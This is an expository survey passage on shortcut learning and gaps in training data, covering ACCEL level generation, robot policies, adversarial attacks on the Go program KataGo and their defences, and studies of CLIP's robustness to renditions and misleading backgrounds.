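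These methods have the same limitation as reweighting, because an adversary that only selects from generated levels cannot find a kind of level that is absent from them. ACCEL also edits levels, so it can create a missing kind if the allowed edits include the necessary change, such as moving the cheese.

Regret is also hard to estimate without knowing the best possible reward. In one game, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to collect every key would waste time. ACCEL usually has to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has earned there. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with so few chests, which probably made the estimates too low. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than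 ordinary training.

### Robots trained on separate datasets

Robots can learn similar shortcuts from very large collections of real data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that turn camera images and, in most cases, written instructions into movements. Many of these models train on Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million recorded episodes but combines many smaller datasets, each with a narrow range of tasks and scenes. When the researchers told three of the models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset.

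Xing and colleagues explain this with a measure of how strongly irrelevant factors, such as the camera angle, predict relevant ones, such as the instruction. For two equally large datasets that have no angles or instructions in common, it is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the variety within the datasets, calculated by adding up the entropy of the angles and of the instructions in each. If each dataset has one angle and one instruction, $C$ = 0 and $\bar I$ = 1, so the angle predicts the instruction perfectly. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common instructions, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ = 8 and $\bar I$ = 1/3. But the angle still reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, which rules out half of the instructions. More variety within each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut, but only an overlap between the datasets can remove it.

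Xing and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on a real robot arm. They took π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, and fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they gave the robot one task with the other task's camera angle, it often did the other task instead, and it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. They then added recordings of a task with a third object, filmed from both angles. Success rose to 75 per cent, and raters no longer saw any shortcut behaviour.

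The added recordings did not show either of the original tasks from its new angle, so the robot must have learned from the third object that the angle did not matter and applied this to the other two. Using an image model to generate the missing views of the original tasks raised success to 55 per cent.

More variety can also make a shortcut worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. A smaller model's success on new pairings fell to zero, because the extra angles made it easier to tell the tasks apart without the instruction. (Misleading cues that affect how language agents use tools belong with the tests on altered questions.)

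### A ring of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. A cyclic group is a ring of connected stones with some of the opponent's stones inside.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than people. To choose a move, it judges positions with a neural network and searches through possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in visits, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

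*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could see how KataGo's network judged any position, but not the network's internal weights. It learned to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring.

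The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary was otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs. The same attack worked on several other superhuman programs, and people could learn to use it.

### Three defences and new adversaries

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's official training. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with such rings, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary.

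For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it had practised with.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks process the board in small neighbourhoods first, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The new program also learned by playing against itself and, with a large search, reached the level of top human players.

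Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table includes the original attack for comparison.

| Program | Adversary | Visits per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
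| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Even so, finding new attacks often took little computing power. Training that adversary to its 81 per cent win rate took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

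The gift attack was the only one that did not use a ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then needed to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked that capture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a signal marking forbidden moves. This weakness was separate from the one involving rings, so training on rings could not be expected to repair it.

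These win rates apply to programs from 2022 to 2024 and may not hold for later versions.

### Too few rings or a faulty rule

One explanation for the ring attack is a coverage gap. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of equal strength that evaluates positions in the same way. If neither side finds a way to exploit a ring, positions with rings will rarely arise in practice games, and training will not correct the program's errors in evaluating them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the vulnerable programs all use it.

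Another explanation is that KataGo's network may have learned a shortcut, using nearby stones to judge whether a group is safe. This would work for most groups but fail on a large ring, whose safety depends on points all the way around it. KataGo's developer suggested this explanation and attributed the shortcut to the network's convolutional design.

The vision transformer experiment counts against convolution as the cause, but not against the local rule. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it might still learn a local rule if that rule usually worked in self-play. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits. This suggests that the two kinds of network had learned related mistakes, but both had trained by self-play, so the result does not distinguish between the explanations.

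Over nine rounds of training, KataGo played thousands of games against ring attacks. It then defended well against familiar attacks but failed against new ones that differed in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. People found these differences slight and the new attacks no harder to defend against. If KataGo had only lacked examples of rings, the training should have made it much better at handling rings in general. The results are consistent with KataGo having learned exceptions to a faulty rule without replacing it.

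They do not prove it, because the training attacks may still have been too similar. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program secure, and that the main obstacle is the computing power needed to find them. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

The two explanations are compatible. The lack of rings in self-play could have left a local rule uncorrected, just as the lack of moved coins in training left the CoinRun agent running right.

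Tseng and colleagues conclude that strong Go programs fail to represent rings as a feature, but they infer this from how the programs play. Researchers could test the conclusion by training a simple classifier to detect from a program's internal network activity whether a group forms a ring, much as Hermann and colleagues did for shape in image classifiers. If the classifier succeeded, researchers could alter that activity and see whether the network's estimate of the group's safety changed.

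### What the added examples taught

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels was enough to teach the agent the intended goal because the feature it had to learn is simple. The coin always looks the same and always earns the reward, so going to the coin works in every level. The agent could already move around and avoid obstacles, so it only had to learn where to go.

In Go, a lost game shows that one particular ring was in danger, but the network has to learn why. To judge a new ring, it must take account of the whole ring, the stones inside it and the stones around it. The added games trained KataGo to handle the patterns they contained, but helped much less with new rings. The share of added examples cannot explain why this worked less well than in CoinRun, because they made up 18 per cent of practice games in each of the nine rounds, while 2 per cent of levels sufficed there.

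The Go test was also much harder because the adversaries trained specifically to find any remaining weaknesses, whereas researchers placed the coins at random. An agent that seems reliable with random coins might still fail in levels chosen by an adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a hint of this when they moved the cheese around a single maze. The number of positions in which agents found the cheese grew with the share of revealing levels in training. Some agents found it in certain positions but not others, so an adversary that could choose the position would have beaten them.

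## CLIP on sketches and paintings

Unlike the CoinRun researchers, who chose what their agents saw in training, developers who collect training data from the web rarely know in detail what it contains, so they can mistake a familiar kind of input for a new one. This happened with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures with text. CLIP recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier models, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise beyond its training data. Later experiments with a similar open dataset traced much of this success to the millions of sketches and paintings that dataset contained.

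### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million web pictures with their accompanying text. At each training step, the networks process $n$ pictures and their $n$ captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, training reduces the contrastive loss

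$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

and the same quantity with pictures and captions swapped. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. With 16,384 pairs in a batch, a typical size in the experiments below, the model has to pick one caption out of 16,384.

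To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the category whose caption is most similar to the picture. Some users average over many wordings of each caption, and *CoDoL* (2025) adds the picture's style to the caption. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples, although CLIP may have seen such examples in training.

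### Effective robustness

CLIP's results on two test sets looked like out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of those categories. Their creators designed both sets to differ in style from ImageNet's photographs. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still lists both as OOD tests for CLIP.

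A high score on sketches might only mean that a model is better overall, because accuracy on new data usually rises with accuracy on familiar data. Effective robustness corrects for this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it for a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

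where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, while CLIP loses about 6. A CLIP model with 75 per cent on ImageNet would therefore score about 69 per cent on the newer set, where the curve predicts 63, and its effective robustness would be 6 points.

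### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training pictures, the kinds of pictures, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in classification, and the contrastive loss. Earlier studies had already provided evidence against the first explanation, finding that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

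To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with category labels. The CLIP model roughly followed the usual trend for ImageNet models. It scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet and 2.7 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch, so learning from captions did not by itself make it good at sketches.

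Without using a language model, Fang and colleagues also matched the accuracy of CLIP trained on 15 million Flickr pictures. They pretrained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on category names that a simple text search found in the captions. They conclude that CLIP's effective robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training pictures. On this account, captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on pictures that nobody has labelled.

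"Almost entirely" may be too strong. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from searching captions for category names. The ordinary classifiers were sometimes more robust on two web collections, but always less robust on the Flickr collection. The loss function therefore affects robustness, and its effect depends on the data. Feuer and colleagues also warn that trends among models with low accuracy, like the one that scored 31.5 per cent, may not hold for better ones.

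Another result from Feuer and colleagues fits the original conclusion quite well. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random Flickr pictures averaged 5.4 per cent accuracy on the shifted test sets. Training on 2.2 million pictures whose captions matched a category name doubled that average to 10.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose only from 11.9 to 16.7 per cent. The researchers treat this as an effect of filtering, but filtering also changes which pictures the model is trained on.

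### Removing near-duplicates

If the variety of its training pictures explains CLIP's performance on sketches and paintings, CLIP may have learned features that work in any style, or it may have trained on pictures almost identical to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04 per cent of them. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 69 per cent of the duplicated sketches, but 35 per cent of the sketches least like anything in the collection. This correlation doesn't establish that the duplicates caused the higher accuracy, because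 sketches that appear in several places on the web may also be easier to recognise.

They therefore removed the similar pictures and trained new models from scratch. They started with the roughly 200 million pictures left in LAION-400M after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. The remaining LAION pictures were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's were.

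Removing the near-duplicates cut 8.3 million pictures, about 4 per cent of the total, and lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. ImageNet models with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would be expected to score only about 14 per cent. CLIP's effective robustness, the gap between its actual and expected accuracy, therefore fell from about 36 points to about 31, so near-duplicates explain only a small part of it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed most of the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

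They also pointed out that if a test picture was a sketch of a dog, they had deleted very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. The model might have combined what it learned from those other sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

### Removing the whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, removed pictures in these styles from the training data. It distinguishes sample contamination, where training includes near-copies of test pictures, from domain contamination, where it includes other pictures in the same style. The group's earlier study had deleted only near-copies, and at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining pictures were sketches, paintings or other renditions.

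Sorting 200 million pictures by style required a domain classifier. One researcher labelled 19,000 pictures from the web collection by hand. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions, and mixtures counted as ambiguous. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and chose one to find natural pictures and another to find renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98 per cent of the validation pictures each one selected were of the right kind, but each then missed more than half the pictures it was meant to find.

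The strict settings yielded 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, with the renditions making up 7.9 per cent of the collection. Looser settings raised the estimated share of renditions to 13.9 per cent. The corresponding estimates for ImageNet's training set were 0.4 and 1.2 per cent. Sketches were therefore rare for models trained on ImageNet but common for models trained on the web.

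The researchers then trained CLIP models on four sets of 57 million pictures. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets. In one test set, for example, about one in ten of the "paintings" they checked was a natural picture. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
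| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural pictures was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web pictures, but slightly more accurate on natural pictures. The first two rows are the best-controlled comparison. The researchers replaced 13 million natural pictures with renditions and changed nothing else, and accuracy on renditions more than doubled. A coverage gap therefore explains most of the difference between CLIP and earlier models on renditions.

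Some ability carried over, since 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing. A model that had never seen a rendition would probably score a little lower, because the strict classifier made mistakes and may have left some renditions among the 57 million pictures. The average also includes easier renditions, such as paintings, which can look quite like photographs.

Training on more natural pictures did not narrow the relative gap. With training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, models trained only on natural pictures were around 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random web pictures on most of the rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger training sets. This is an extrapolation, although the ratio was stable over a fourteenfold range.

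Later training on photographs can have a similar effect. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet, and describes this as consistent with domain contamination.

### Mixing natural pictures and renditions

The same researchers varied the mixture while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. The paper's text gives the best overall ratio as one to three natural pictures for each rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio. Only about 8 to 14 per cent of the random web pictures were clear renditions, yet training on them gave almost the same accuracy on renditions as the mixture containing 13 million renditions, or 23 per cent of its pictures. The random set also contained many ambiguous pictures, which may have helped.

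In another experiment, they started with different numbers of natural pictures and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. The models must therefore have learned something from natural pictures that also applied to renditions. But adding a few renditions still helped more than adding a much larger number of natural pictures.

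A small dose of renditions works here, as in the dose test by Liu and colleagues. This suggests that a CLIP model trained on photographs has already learned much of what it needs for sketches, and that renditions teach it to apply what it has learned to a new style.

### Sketches of other things

The experiments so far do not show whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with much smaller training sets in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They combined captioned photographs with pictures from DomainNet, which covers 345 categories in several styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw (very simple line drawings).

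In the main test, the model classified sketches from certain categories, choosing among all the categories in DomainNet. The researchers kept the test sketches the same and varied the training pictures, but every training set included photographs of all the categories.

| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2% |
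| Sketches of things outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of things outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches of the tested categories too | 44.3% |

Adding images in four other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. This fits Wiles and colleagues' condition that a model must see at least two values of an attribute, here style, to learn to ignore it. Adding both the other styles and sketches of unrelated things closed 70 per cent of the gap between 19.5 and 44.3 per cent accuracy, although none of the added sketches showed the tested categories.

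Training on sketches of other DomainNet categories did not help, and it slightly lowered accuracy when the model had also seen the other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of, say, 100 categories, the model can learn to rule out all other categories whenever it sees a sketch. Sketches of things outside DomainNet cannot create this shortcut, because those things are not among the possible answers. The comparison is imperfect because these sketches came from ImageNet-Sketch and may have differed in other ways too. But it suggests that partly filling a coverage gap can create a shortcut, much as viewpoint could become a cue for the type of car.

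Kempf and colleagues suggest that this ability to combine a familiar style with a familiar object could explain why CLIP did so well after near-duplicates were removed. That is plausible, but images were removed because they resembled the test sketches, not because of their category. Some dog sketches that looked unlike the test sketches probably remained, so the model may not have needed to combine style and object.

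Classifiers trained with category labels also improved as the researchers added styles, but CLIP stayed ahead. Kempf and colleagues think the more detailed information in captions may be responsible, which is another reason to doubt that varied pictures fully explain CLIP's performance. In related work on image generators, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on combinations of attributes such as colour and shape and found that the number of different combinations mattered more than the number of pictures. Madan and colleagues had found much the same for cars and viewpoints.

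### Missing pictures or reliance on texture

A shortcut could also explain the results of removing renditions. The researchers sorted pictures by texture, so nearly all the natural pictures used for training had fine texture. The model may have failed on sketches because it had learned to recognise objects by texture, although researchers disagree about how strongly networks trained on photographs rely on it. If so, renditions help because the model can learn from them to recognise objects without texture.

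The results for sketches fit both shortcut learning and coverage gaps. Clip art and infographics have simplified textures, so adding them to the training data could have made the model rely less on texture. They also contain outlines and flat shapes like those in sketches, so they could have supplied visual patterns that the training data lacked.

Kempf and colleagues trained a model on photographs, pictures in four other styles, and Quickdraw drawings of only some categories. It correctly classified 50.7 per cent of new drawings in the categories it had seen drawn, but only 1.7 per cent in the others. The model could recognise drawings without texture, so reliance on texture cannot be the main reason it failed on the other categories. It may have learned to rule out categories it had never seen in this style, as it may have done for sketches. Kempf and colleagues offer another explanation.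 Their measurements inside the network showed that it processed Quickdraw drawings more separately than pictures in other styles. What it learned about dogs from photographs and paintings may therefore have been little help in recognising a line drawing of one.

They also tested whether the separation came from captions that named the style. Without such captions, the model's final representations of Quickdraw pictures moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell to 0.7 per cent. The earlier layers still processed the drawings differently.

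Generated pictures have the same limitation. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs per category and used an image generator to produce versions in other styles. Classifiers trained on these versions improved considerably on clip art, paintings and sketches but little on Quickdraw, probably because the generator could not produce such simple drawings. The classifiers were not trained on real pictures in these styles, but the generator presumably was, so its training data may have filled the gap indirectly.

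A more direct test would take the CLIP model trained only on natural pictures and add pictures with misleading textures, such as the stylised photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used, but no drawings. If accuracy on sketches then rose nearly to the level of the mixed training sets, reliance on texture would be the better explanation. However, stylised photographs also add variety, so the test would need a control like the edge maps that Mummadi and colleagues used. (CLIP's reliance on backgrounds is a separate problem and belongs with the tests on large vision-language models.)

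### How accuracy depends on the number of examples

A training set can also lack the object itself, and the number of examples of an object seems to matter a great deal. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, in 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. To measure how often a concept occurred in training, they counted the image-caption pairs in which its name appeared in the caption and a tagging model found it in the image.

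Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of this count. If concept $c$ occurs in $n_c$ training pairs, then on average

$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx a + b \log_{10} n_c$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the law. With $a = 0$ and $b = 10$ percentage points, a model would have an accuracy of 20 per cent on a concept with 100 examples, 30 per cent with 1,000 and 40 per cent with 10,000. Each gain of 10 points takes ten times as many examples, so the step from 20 to 30 per cent takes 900 more and the step from 30 to 40 per cent takes 9,000 more. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

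Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy fell substantially overall, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data. This suggests that near-copies of test pictures are not the only reason common concepts score higher. Rare concepts might also be harder to recognise, since many are species that look much like their relatives. This is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a very different mix of concepts.

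Collecting more pictures from the web is an inefficient way to fill such gaps. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in every collection studied, and the same concepts tended to be common or rare in each, even though the collections differed greatly in size and in how their pictures were selected. A larger collection therefore has more examples of rare concepts, but most of the added pictures show common ones.

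Sketches were an easier gap to fill, probably because one style applies to many objects. Kempf and colleagues found that training on sketches of cats can help a model recognise sketches of dogs. But a model learns little about what a wormsnake looks like from pictures of cats.

Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 rare concepts, including wormsnakes, eggnog and tropical kingbirds. Forty CLIP models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for more capable models. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

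## Background and context cues in large vision-language models

CLIP's web training data included the sketches and paintings that ImageNet lacks, but training on it did not necessarily break misleading links between objects and their surroundings. If most captioned pictures of polar bears show snow, a larger collection will mainly add more bears on snow. Tests on CLIP, and on chat models that accept pictures, show that surroundings still affect the answers. The size of this effect is harder to measure because the pictures that expose it are often difficult for other reasons too.

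### Animals in unusual surroundings

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to look for shortcuts that CLIP had learned from its own training data. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate in the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in the hard group. The resulting test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

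The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent on grass. It recognised 87.8 per cent of vultures in the sky and 41.8 per cent in trees. The table gives overall accuracy for that model and several others, with each CLIP model's training data in brackets. ViT-B/32 is a fairly small vision transformer and ViT-L/14 is a larger one.

| Model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
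|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-400M), used to choose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp, a filtered web collection) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

The first row overstates the problem, because the groups were chosen to make that model's drop large. Wang and colleagues excluded that model's architecture and training data when they compared the effects of scale. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops. More data alone made little difference. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion images reduced a medium-sized model's drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

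Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet models were less affected than CLIP models, and concluded that the test captures shortcuts specific to CLIP. But the ImageNet models in the table still lost about 15 points, and the researchers had used a CLIP model to choose the photographs. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a different set of cues, some already known from particular datasets. There, CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, though it did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture. The ranking evidently depends on where the researchers found their cues.

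CLIP's contrastive loss does not seem to prevent it from relying on background cues. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which usually appeared on its own background colour. When the colours changed, the contrastive loss gave no clear advantage over ordinary training, even if the training captions had named the colour.

### The same animals without their backgrounds

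The easy and hard photographs in CounterAnimal differ in more than their backgrounds. A polar bear on grass may be hard to recognise because the grass is misleading, or because the bear is farther away or in an unusual pose. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, separated these explanations by removing the backgrounds. If the backgrounds caused the whole drop in accuracy, the two groups should then be about equally easy to recognise.

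The researchers used a segmentation model to outline the objects in a picture, then replaced everything outside one outline with grey. They cropped the result to the object, enlarged it and gave it to CLIP. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the difference between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the background. For two models trained on filtered data, the difference hardly changed, at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other.

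One weakness of this test is that the researchers chose the outline on which CLIP gave the right answer the highest probability, which could favour a revealing piece of background. But the difference was still 8.8 points when they ignored the right answer and chose the outline about which several CLIP models were most certain. Cropping is a more serious complication because it makes small animals larger, so some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may reflect size rather than background. On the other hand, an outline can preserve a pose that goes with a background, such as the spread wings of a flamingo in the sky.

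Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined individual errors instead. Their method groups similar patches of a picture into regions and stops CLIP from using one region at a time. If $s$ is the similarity between picture and caption, and $s_k$ the similarity without region $k$, the region's importance is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

An error counted as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. A medium-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, and background-driven errors made up 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of those mistakes. That is about 2.0 and 3.4 of every 100 photographs, so backgrounds would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs. Most errors confused similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

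Counting errors by their most important region probably understates the background's effect. If a jaguar and a cheetah score almost the same, a small contribution from the background can decide the answer even though the animal is still the most important region. Removing the background captures such cases. On the available evidence, backgrounds cause some of the drop on CounterAnimal but probably less than half of it in OpenAI's larger model. The hard photographs have misleading backgrounds, but they also seem to be more difficult in other ways and may be rarer in training. Wang and colleagues chose them by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often each animal appears on each background.

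### CLIP on Waterbirds

Waterbirds gives a cleaner comparison because its creators pasted the same kinds of bird onto both water and land backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained their own version of CLIP and tested it on the 5,794 test pictures without training it on Waterbirds.

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
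| Waterbirds | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Landbirds | 38.8% | 71.7% |

The wrong background lowered accuracy by about 32 points for both types of bird. They report a similar pattern for OpenAI's CLIP. All four groups contain pasted birds, so the artificial look of the pictures cannot easily explain the drop. The skewed Waterbirds training set cannot explain it either, because the model was not trained on it. The model must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from captioned pictures, so the test pictures cause errors more because their backgrounds are misleading than because such pictures are rare.

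On Waterbirds, unlike on CounterAnimal, the background accounts for most of the errors in the worst group. Rubinstein and colleagues found that removing the background raised the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 83.6 to 96.0 per cent, close to the 96.7 per cent they obtained with hand-checked outlines of the birds.

SigLIP 2, a more recent model that also learns to match pictures with text, did no better on this test than a medium-sized CLIP model. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) measured a worst-group accuracy of 50.9 per cent for SigLIP 2 and 51.3 per cent for CLIP. These scores are far below 83.6 per cent, partly because the models were smaller, and the wording of the answer choices may matter too. Rubinstein and colleagues had CLIP choose among names of bird species and then sorted its answer into the two types. A species name describes a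 particular bird, while captions that contain a word like "waterbird" may often accompany pictures of water.

Zaazou and Thomas also investigated how the background enters the answer. They pasted objects onto random scenes and compared the model's representation of the whole picture, $v_{ab}$, with the sum of its representations of the object alone, $v_a$, and the scene alone, $v_b$:

$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

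A value of 1 means that the representation of the whole picture points in the same direction as the sum. The average over 300,000 pictures was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet. If the representations add up, their similarities to a caption do too, and a strong background can outweigh the bird, as in the Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied.

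Zaazou and Thomas propose pasting each object onto many random backgrounds and averaging the representations, so that the background's contribution is the same for every object. They then train the model to produce this average for the object on any background. With a new output layer trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy exceeded 90 per cent, even when that training set had no counterexamples. But the earlier stage had used birds from the same collection as Waterbirds, pasted onto random scenes, so the model had already been trained on the missing combinations.

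### Smaller objects and new viewpoints

Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 kinds of background, so that they could vary the background separately from other factors. They then altered these pictures in other ways, such as shrinking the object or changing the viewpoint. The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others.

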